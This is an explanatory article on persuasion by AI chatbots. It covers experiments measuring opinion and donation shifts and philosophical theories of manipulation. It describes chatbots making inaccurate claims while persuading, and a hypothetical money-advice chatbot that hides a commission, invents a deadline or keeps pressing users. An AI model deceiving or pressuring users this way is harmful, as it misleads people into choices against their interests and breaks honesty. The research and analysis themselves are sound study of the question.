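# Users' acceptance of persuasion by AI systems, and how manipulation is defined and measured

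## Persuasion by chatbots and how experiments measure it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Most research on it concerns chatbots, programs that hold a written conversation with a user. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. People ask chatbots about politics, health and money, and a company, campaign or government that operates one can instruct it to argue for a position. A conversation of about ten minutes is enough to shift many people's stated opinions. Philosophers disagree about whether the acceptability of such a shift depends on how the chatbot caused it, what resulted from it, or what the person had agreed to.

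### Persuasion and its neighbours

In the wide sense, persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether by good or bad means. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that some authors use the word for both rational persuasion and manipulation, while others use it only for rational persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the social scientist Simon (2026) uses the narrow sense and contrasts persuasion with manipulation, which works by deceiving people. The wide sense suits experiments better because a researcher who tells a model to change someone's mind does not know in advance which means it will use.

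Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine and reject, as when a doctor goes through a drug's trial results with a patient. Coercion gets someone to act by force or by threats that leave no reasonable alternative. Nudging changes how options are presented, for instance by making one the default, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. A common example is guilt-tripping a friend into lending money. Scholars disagree about exactly what makes influence manipulative and which nudges qualify.

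Suppose a user with £5,000 to save asks the chatbot on a money-advice website where to keep it. The website's operator earns a commission when someone opens a particular savings account, and has told the chatbot to steer users towards it.

In variant A, the chatbot tells the user the truth about the account, including the interest rate and the withdrawal terms, but never mentions the commission. In variant B, it discloses the commission at the start, then falsely tells the user that the rate ends at midnight. In variant C, it discloses everything and says nothing false, but when the user would rather think it over, it brings up the account again, and does so again after the next refusal.

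The user can close the window and lose nothing, so none of this is coercion. But something different seems off in each variant. A theory based on hidden influence applies most readily to A, and one based on trickery or pressure to B and C.

### What it can mean to accept persuasion

A user who opens the account has accepted the persuasion in one sense, but "accepting" can refer to at least four different facts about a person.

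In the plainest sense, a person accepts persuasion when their view or behaviour changes. Researchers use "attitude change" to mean the difference between the views a person states before and after a conversation. Approval, which is separate from attitude change, means that the user rates the chatbot or the conversation favourably, as helpful, warm or trustworthy. Consent is permission to be influenced, given with adequate information and understanding and without controlling pressure. Endorsement comes afterwards, when a person learns what caused the change in their view and is still content with it.

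A user can easily show some of these without the others. In variant A, the user might open the account, give the chatbot five stars, and be furious a week later on reading about the commission. That user shows attitude change and approval, but not consent to a sales pitch or endorsement. In variant C, another user might think well of the chatbot's candour but refuse the account and never come back. A survey finding that people "accept" AI persuasion is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which of the four it measured. Persuasion experiments nearly always measure the first and often the second.

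### How an experiment measures the effect

Reading a chatbot's messages shows whether they contain arguments, but not whether those arguments persuade users. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, argues that this depends on who the user is, what they already thought and where the exchange takes place. The institute therefore relies on randomised trials with people.

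In a typical trial, researchers recruit and pay participants, usually through an online platform. Participants read a consent form, then rate their agreement with a statement on some issue, such as a proposed tax, from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns each of them to a treatment group or a control group. Each person in the treatment group has a written conversation with a chatbot. The researchers instruct the chatbot through its system prompt, a text that users normally do not see, which names the position to argue for and often the strategy to use. The control group has no persuasive conversation, though its members may chat with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again.

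Suppose, with invented figures, that the treatment group's average agreement goes from 40 to 52 and the control group's from 41 to 43. The treated participants moved by 12 points, but the control group moved by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps because answering the same question twice made people think. The estimated effect of the conversation is

(52 − 40) − (43 − 41) = 10 points.

Published studies usually estimate this effect by comparing the two groups' final ratings and adjusting for the first ratings by regression, a statistical method that estimates how far a person's first rating predicts the last. If each extra point at the start predicts 0.9 points at the end, the treatment group, which began one point lower, would be expected to finish 0.9 points lower if the conversation had no effect. The estimated effect is therefore (52 − 43) + 0.9 = 9.9 points. It can be attributed to the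 conversation because random assignment means that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in the conversation they had.

The result is an average, so an effect of 10 points could mean that every participant moved by about 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest did not move. The experiment also cannot show how the conversation affected any one participant, because nobody can observe what that person would have answered without it.

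### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this design. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

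The researchers then tested what drives the effect. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for basic training associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Changes developers make after basic training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by about 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade a participant most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, a freely available model small enough to run on a laptop, this raised the effect from roughly 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

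Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point, much less than its reputation suggests. The model received each participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some conditions also their age, gender and politics.

The choice of strategy mattered more. The system prompt assigned the model one of eight strategies at random, including telling stories, appealing to the participant's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens at length before arguing. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructing it only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

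People moved most when they heard the most evidence, but the conditions that raised persuasion also tended to lower accuracy, which weakens the case that chatbots persuade rationally. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check 466,769 claims, after finding that its verdicts on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, against 78% under the other prompts. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted to be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

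The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a large model to make information up. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary instruction to inform, but was no more persuasive. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones had no additional persuasive effect. The errors seem more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. Still, a user who changes their mind because of a false statistic has not been given sound reasons, whatever caused the error.

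### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI Security Institute, compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of humans, including skilled persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them. The debaters, tournament winners and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

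| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models were more persuasive than every human group, and no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

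Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which may have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI to human message length and speed did eliminate its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the earlier finding that the number of claims accounts for much of the AI's persuasiveness. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limits changed other things too. They also lowered participants'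 sense that their partner understood them, though by less than they lowered participants' ratings of the arguments.

People can change their rating on an opinion scale without giving anything up, and earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and behaviour can differ. The last experiment therefore measured donations. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Participants who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group that had chatted about something unrelated. Those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, over three times the canvassers' effect.

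Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers for the strength of its arguments, how much it had taught them, its empathy and how enjoyable it was to talk to. Such approval was a poor guide to honesty. In the experiments on political issues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

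Acceptance can also mean consent or endorsement. Everyone in these experiments gave informed consent to take part in research, but this fell short of consent to a particular attempt at persuasion by a particular kind of persuader, because participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine. The standard design cannot measure endorsement. In the 2025 study, for instance, participants gave their second rating before the researchers debriefed them.

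The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. When participants received a new offer of £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. The small remaining effect on political attitudes is some evidence of real persuasion, since people who had only been telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have little reason to continue for months.

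How far these findings apply to ordinary life is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to such systems, so their effects ought to be visible, and finds no evidence that they are. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise doubts that AI's advantage over professionals extends outside the lab. Simon argues that persuading people is easy once you have their attention, which is hard to get. These doubts are compatible with the experiments, which measure how a conversation affects people who are paid to have it. The doubts apply most strongly to predictions about elections, where a campaign has to find people willing to argue with its chatbot for fifteen minutes, and less to cases like the savings account, where the user started the conversation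 and asked for advice.

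## Manipulation as hidden influence that bypasses reason

In variant A of the savings-account example, the chatbot says nothing false and does not pressure the user, yet its silence about the commission seems wrong. One explanation is that the user could not weigh a fact they did not have. Many related theories build on this idea. They hold that manipulation works by bypassing a person's reasoning, but they disagree about what bypassing requires.

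### Influence that skips deliberation

On the most literal reading, manipulation that bypasses reason produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people tend to imagine it, in which a message to drink Coke flashes past too quickly to notice and makes the audience buy one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, such techniques almost certainly work much less well than people think, but one that did work would be a clear case of manipulation. Conditioning would be another. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and who was soon lecturing from the hallway.

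In papers from 2007 and 2014, the philosopher Eric Cave defined "motive manipulation" as influence that works through unconscious motives instead of a person's "concerns", his term for the things they consciously care about. For example, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a friend could trigger the friend's unconscious compulsion to check the stove when they are halfway to the theatre, and so make them both miss the opening.

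Cave did not claim that all manipulation works like this, and a definition that required it would exclude nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics one person might use to influence another, including charming them, exaggerating the advantages of a choice, making them feel guilty, nagging them, undermining their confidence in their own judgement and threatening to sulk. None of these shuts down the other person's deliberation. Someone who feels guilty, for example, still thinks about what to do and considers the guilt in deciding. Persuasion by a chatbot would also rarely count as manipulation under such a definition, because users have to read and understand a message before it can change their minds.

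### Influence that escapes notice

On a less demanding version of this view, a person can deliberate as usual and still be manipulated, provided they do not notice what is influencing their deliberation. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early form of this version in *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981). Noggle (2021) describes four conditions in Ware's analysis in *Manipulation in Politics*. For A to manipulate B, A must change B's tastes, values or choices, or B's reasons for them. A must limit B's alternatives or "structure" them, for instance by withholding information, so that B becomes more likely to choose as A wishes. B must not know, or not understand, how A is affecting the choice. Finally, people would normally hold someone in A's position morally responsible for the results. Ware distinguishes manipulation from other uses of power by B's ignorance.

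According to Alan Strudler (2005), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person manipulates someone if they change that person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Strudler did not claim that all manipulation works this way. His account suggests testing variant A by asking whether the user would still have opened the account after hearing about the commission.

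The best-known version is in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. An influence is hidden if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

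One way to manipulate someone is to lie. Someone who wants their partner to clean the house could falsely say that the partner's mother is coming to visit. Another way is to exploit a mental shortcut. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because the placement is meant to work without their noticing, though they think the benefit may justify it. They do not object to nutrition labels, which encourage customers to stop and think.

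This view is appealing because people cannot examine an influence they do not notice. A shopper who knows that a salesperson earns commission can discount the salesperson's praise for a product, get a second opinion or buy it anyway, so the influence becomes one more consideration in the shopper's own decision. When the influence stays hidden, the shopper acts for reasons they cannot recognise, perhaps towards an end they would have rejected. This would explain why people who discover they were manipulated often say they feel played, whereas victims of coercion, who knew all along what was happening, resent the threat.

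Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the hidden-influence view but gives one of the better arguments for it, which is that secrecy distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and influence that seems acceptable. If someone sees what the manipulator is doing and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If they go along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion.

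The definition needs to limit how much a person has to know. Few smokers understand the psychology by which a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet affects them, but it would be odd to call every such photograph manipulative for that reason. Smokers do know roughly why the photograph is there, which is that health officials want them to quit. If drinks companies had bribed the officials to get smokers to switch to alcohol, smokers would be wrong about who was influencing them and why. That kind of mistake seems to matter much more than not understanding the psychology.

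### Manipulation in plain sight

A great deal of everyday manipulation is obvious to its target. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels terribly guilty and cancels. In a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, an employee wants a recovering alcoholic to relapse and lose a promotion to him. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide his motive.

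Klenk adds a digital case. Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator in such cases is trying to hide the tactic and failing. On their strict view, someone has succeeded in manipulating a person only if that person was unaware of it. This explanation fits some guilt trips, but it doesn't fit Mike very well. He need not have tried to hide anything, and it seems strange to call what he did a failed attempt when Janice cancelled her trip.

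Klenk objects that, on the hidden-influence view, whether someone is manipulated depends on how alert they are. A car salesperson who plays on a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues will think of the car would stop being a manipulator if the buyer noticed the tactic. Klenk worries that policymakers who accepted this view would teach the public to be vigilant when they should be restraining manipulators.

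This objection seems weaker than the examples. People can blame a liar for trying to deceive them even if nobody believes the lie. Susser and colleagues can likewise say that the salesperson attempted manipulation and deserves blame for it. They can't say this about Mike, because his tactic worked even though Janice could see it.

Another reply is that successful open manipulation is really coercion. If Janice saw what her father was doing and still could not resist, perhaps he forced her. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad holds this view, and Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues against it using examples of seduction. Coercion normally excuses what a person does under it, so if open seduction were coercion, a husband could escape all blame for adultery by proving that someone had openly seduced him.

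Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives, and the doctors they visit know what the visit is for. The practice still works, or the companies would not keep paying for it, but it would be absurd to say that the representatives coerce the doctors. Cohen also points out that people usually have more control over an influence they can see. If open seduction were coercive, hidden seduction would be even more coercive, and very little would be left to call "manipulation".

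### Influence with a hidden purpose

Perhaps a person can notice the influence and still be manipulated, if they are mistaken about its purpose. Bělohrad (2019) holds that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, similarly defines a manipulator as someone who tries to move another person away from what they would otherwise want or do, by methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. One of Whitfield's starting cases is a lobbying group that prints its marketing to look like a utility bill to get more people's attention.

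This improves on the hidden-influence view in some cases. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys Othello while posing as his friend. Othello knows that Iago is advising him but does not know why, so he sees no need to question the advice. The same is true of a customer who mistakes a sales pitch for impartial guidance.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging. A teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone has no hidden purpose, and neither do adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Whitfield's term "deniable" covers some guilt trips, since a parent can always say they were only expressing a worry, but it does not cover the pestering, because the teenager has nothing to deny. The pestering would work just as well, and be just as manipulative, if the teenager announced at the start that it would go on until they got the phone.

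Bělohrad replies that what matters is whether manipulators could be fully explicit about what they are doing. A parent who said "I am going to make you feel guilty so that you cancel" would probably fail. Cohen answers that a daughter who recognizes the guilt trip already knows what her parent would be announcing, and may still give in. Cohen adds that some influences work even when they are fully announced. For example, growing evidence suggests that a placebo can help patients even when their doctors tell them what it is. The guilt trip seems a better example than the placebo, because a patient who knows all this and takes the pill anyway hardly seems manipulated.

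Bělohrad concludes that all manipulation involves deception, because a manipulator who hides their intentions gives the other person false beliefs about them. Cohen disputes this step too. A buyer who doesn't tell a seller why they want something withholds information but does not deceive the seller. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that silence can become deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide the information.

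This is directly relevant to variant A. Someone who asks a money-advice website where to keep £5,000 can reasonably expect to be told that the site earns a commission on one of the answers. They have less reason to expect a similar disclosure from a bank's own sales chatbot, because they already know whose products it is selling.

### Influence that makes people reason worse

The philosopher Joseph Raz described manipulation without mentioning secrecy. He wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one version of this view, a manipulator brings non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. Mike's guilt trip would then count as manipulation even though Janice can see it, because she learns nothing new about how dangerous New York is from her father's distress.

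However, many non-rational influences seem acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving, which may frighten people without telling them anything new. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make a good impression, although wearing a suit once is almost no evidence of what they are like day to day. A parent who asks a child to imagine being the one left out of the game is appealing to the child's feelings.

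A defender of the theory could say that fear of lung cancer is a rational response to smoking, so the warning does appeal to reason. This seems right about the warning, but it means that some emotional appeals are rational and others are not. The defender then has to explain how to tell them apart, which is very close to what a definition of manipulation was supposed to do.

Some more recent accounts focus on how well a person responds to their reasons. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that at least some manipulation involves intentionally using non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". For Gorin (2018), manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and it can do so without bypassing or damaging anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond adequately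 to their reasons for action. As a result, the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

These accounts fit the earlier examples better. A graphic warning can help smokers take a danger they already know about as seriously as they should. A guilt trip, hidden or not, can give a parent's anxiety far more weight than it deserves.

The accounts also fit chatbots, which influence people through arguments. A user who is given dozens of factual claims in a few minutes, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, is reasoning about them, but may be reasoning worse than before. But Hanna, Gorin and Renzo all require the influencer to worsen the person's reasoning on purpose, so false claims that are only a by-product would not count as manipulation.

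These accounts need to specify which reasons count. A person's objective reasons depend on the facts, while their subjective reasons depend on what they believe. Prudential reasons concern a person's own interests and can conflict with moral reasons. If Janice's parents really will be miserable all week, Mike's guilt trip may make her respond worse to her prudential reasons, since she would have enjoyed New York, but better to any moral reason she has to spare them. Mike himself thinks she ought to feel guilty. We can't use the theory to determine whether he manipulated her until it specifies which kind of reason counts.

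### Verdicts on the savings account

The table applies the five versions to the chatbot on the money-advice website, treating the operator's intentions as the ones that matter.

| Manipulation as | A: undisclosed commission | B: false deadline | C: repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that skips deliberation | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence with a hidden purpose | Yes | Yes, if the plan to mislead counts | No |
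| Non-rational influence | Probably not | Disputable | Yes |
| Influence that makes people respond worse to reasons | Yes for Gorin, no for Hanna, unclear for Renzo | Yes, if objective reasons count | Depends on why the user gives in |

In variant A, the first "yes" assumes that the user could not easily have found out about the commission. A notice at the bottom of the web page would make this question harder to decide. Hanna's view requires a non-rational influence, which is difficult to find because everything the chatbot says about the account is true and relevant. Gorin's view does not require one. The operator told the chatbot to steer users towards this account whatever their needs, so its recommendation does not track their reasons even if each sentence is accurate. Renzo's verdict depends on whether the missing fact interferes with the user's efforts to choose well. The commission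 does not affect the interest rate, but it matters a good deal to how far the user should trust the recommendation.

The user in variant B may reason flawlessly, since it would be sensible to act tonight if the rate really did end at midnight. Nothing is wrong with the user's response under a theory that considers only subjective reasons, and defenders of a theory of non-rational influence have to explain why a false but relevant statement counts as non-rational. The problem is clearer under a theory based on objective reasons, because there was no deadline and so no reason to hurry. On Renzo's view, this can be manipulation even if the account is the best on the market, since the user would be making the right choice because of a false deadline.

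Variant C is not manipulation under either theory based on concealment, because the chatbot has disclosed the commission and is plainly trying to get the user to open the account. It is manipulation under the non-rational version, because asking again adds no new reason. Under the reason-tracking accounts, the answer depends on how the repetition affected the user. A user who gives in just to make the chatbot stop has opened a savings account for a reason unrelated to saving, and could have stopped the requests by closing the window. But if the third request makes the user realise that they have been putting off a sensible decision for months, it has improved their deliberation and would not be manipulation on Hanna's account.

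## Manipulation as trickery or pressure

People would readily call both a false deadline and a chatbot that keeps repeating a request manipulative, though the two have little in common. Theories that define manipulation as bypassing reason struggle to cover both. Other philosophers model manipulation on wrongs that people understand better. Some treat it as trickery, similar to deception, while others treat it as pressure, similar to coercion but too weak to force anyone.

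### Trickery

Deception gives a person a false belief. On the trickery view, inducing any faulty state of mind is manipulation, and a false belief is only one kind. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological levers, each with an ideal setting. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from that setting.

Beliefs should be true. A swindler violates this standard when he poses as a police officer and asks a woman to withdraw her life savings to help catch a dishonest bank teller. People should also attend to what is relevant to their decision. A manipulator can interfere with this without lying, by using red herrings or by giving people so much irrelevant information that they overlook the important facts. Iago's hints lead Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence that his wife is unfaithful.

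A person's desires should match what they think they have most reason to do. Temptation disrupts this match, as when Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread.

Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it when mild regret would be appropriate. Or suppose Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack wants Jill to be anxious so that she will be easier to bully, so he reminds her that her employer may be planning lay-offs. Her fear may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

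This theory helps distinguish acceptable emotional appeals from manipulative ones. The same technique can be either, depending on whether it moves the listener's emotions towards or away from the ideal. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is moving the listener's emotions towards the ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling".

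The philosopher Claudia Mills (1995) proposed a narrower version, in which a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Barnhill objects in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. For example, someone selling a house might bake cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers keener. Barnhill considers this manipulative because a pleasant smell on one afternoon is a poor basis for buying a house. A bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window is not being manipulative, since the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

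Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's theory but thinks it counts too much influence as manipulation. In one of her hypothetical cases, an adviser tells a president that invading a country will help him win re-election. The advice makes the president more selfish than he ought to be, but Barnhill regards it as ordinary persuasion. Her 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, therefore counts influence as manipulation only if it makes someone fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances. The word "typically" allows for manipulation that helps its target. Barnhill thinks a nurse manipulates a stubborn patient if she flirts with him until he takes his heart medicine, even though this does him good.

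In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation need not produce any fault in the person manipulated. In one example, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for help. The father has his hand in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates make the beggar's need look more urgent. He gives, though he would not have done so in the street a minute earlier. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him, even though giving fit the father's values. A defender of the trickery view could call this good timing rather than manipulation. That reply is plausible, but less so if the beggar had arranged the scene.

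### Whose standard counts

People disagree about which beliefs are relevant and which emotions are appropriate, so defenders of the trickery view must specify whose standard determines whether a state of mind is faulty. Noggle uses the influencer's standard in *Manipulative Actions*, so Mike manipulates Janice by making her feel guilty only if he thinks she should not feel that guilty. In Barnhill's version of the story, Mike really objects to the cost of the trip and thinks the guilt is excessive, so he is manipulating her.

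Noggle argues mainly by comparing manipulation to lying. Whether someone lies depends on what they believe, so a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but not a liar. By the same reasoning, an advertiser who sincerely believes in a product and in the feelings it inspires is not a manipulator. Noggle also argues that a rule against manipulation is of little use unless people can tell when they are breaking it. They can examine their own intentions, but they may be unable to know which emotion is really appropriate.

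This makes sincerity a very strong defence against the charge of manipulation. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up fears he believes are justified is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines a racist school principal who speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from an oppressed group to make her feel afraid and inferior, as he thinks she ought to. Noggle's theory implies that the principal does not manipulate her, because he is moving her towards what he considers her ideal state. Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. On Noggle's theory, Egon could lie, flatter and play on people's emotions for his own benefit without manipulating them.

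Jason Hanna and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefer an objective standard, which depends on whether the state of mind really is faulty. This gives more natural results for the principal and Egon, but it has trouble with liars whose claims happen to be true. Suppose the operator of the money-advice website has its chatbot say that no other bank pays a higher rate. The operator believes this is false, but doesn't know that the only better-paying bank cut its rate that morning. The user ends up with a true belief, which is not faulty by an objective standard, even though the operator, by its own standard, was trying to mislead.

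The opposite case is more common with chatbots. Suppose the operator gives the chatbot the correct terms and wants it to report them accurately, but the chatbot tells the user that withdrawals are free when they cost 90 days' interest. By the influencer's standard, the operator has not manipulated the user, because it was trying to give them a true belief. By an objective standard, the user's belief is faulty whatever anyone intended. The user has a reason to complain, but a faulty belief alone seems too little for manipulation, since a doctor who honestly misread a chart would then count as a manipulator. Hanna's proposal avoids this result by also requiring that the influencer use non-rational means on purpose.

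An operator can also be careless. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, argues that the trickery view should cover "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without caring whether it is true. An operator may know that its chatbot often gets the terms wrong and do nothing because sales are good. It doesn't intend any particular falsehood, but it can hardly be called sincere. For chatbots, asking whether the operator cares about accuracy seems more useful than asking whether someone intended a given sentence to mislead, because operators can't foresee every sentence but can find out how often their chatbots make mistakes.

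### Pressure

The trickery view does not easily account for nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which can work without causing false beliefs. For example, a teenager who repeatedly asks for a phone may pressure a parent without misleading them about anything.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who wants a patient to take a medically necessary drug. The doctor makes clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient is not convinced that taking the drug is best, but feels intimidated and agrees because agreeing seems likely to improve their relationship. Nobody has lied to the patient, and the patient could refuse, though doing so would be awkward and difficult. Faden and colleagues classify cases like this, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

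The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1989) places ways of getting people to act on a "spectrum of force" that runs from physical compulsion through coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) suggest that coercion begins when incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. In their account, manipulative pressure is weaker and works on features of a person's motivation that the manipulator thinks they can exploit.

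Manipulation evidently differs from coercion in the kind of pressure used, as well as the amount. In an example from Cohen, a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In another, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for the shoes. The offer may be much harder to resist, but people would normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

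Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, because many familiar tricks involve no pressure. For example, someone who mentions their preferred option first, knowing that the order affects what people choose, does not make the other options harder to take. Faden and colleagues recognise manipulation of information as a separate category, so they can hold that non-coercive pressure is enough for manipulation without holding that manipulation requires it.

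### Attempts to join the two

The simplest way to cover both is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow (1978) began with a definition of this kind, in which a manipulator uses deception or pressure, or plays on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure as a separate item because he thought it was manipulative only when it exploits a weakness that the manipulator expects to make the person unable to resist. His final definition is influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

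Noggle retells Rudinow's story of Smith, who wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith climbs a water tower and waits for the police to talk him down. They bring him back and recommend that the clinic keep him for observation. Smith has misled the police into thinking he is a suicide risk, but the admitting officer knows exactly what he is doing and has to admit him anyway. It seems natural to say that he manipulated all of them.

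An either-or definition can classify both parts of Smith's plan, but it does not explain why they are the same kind of thing. Patricia Greenspan (2003) suggested that manipulation is a hybrid, with "a foot in both" coercion and deception. This fits a teenager who pressures a friend to smoke with the exaggerated claim that everyone will despise him if he doesn't. But if the claim were true, the teenager would be applying pressure without deception, and misdirection can deceive people without pressuring them. If both are manipulation, a definition that requires a mixture is too narrow.

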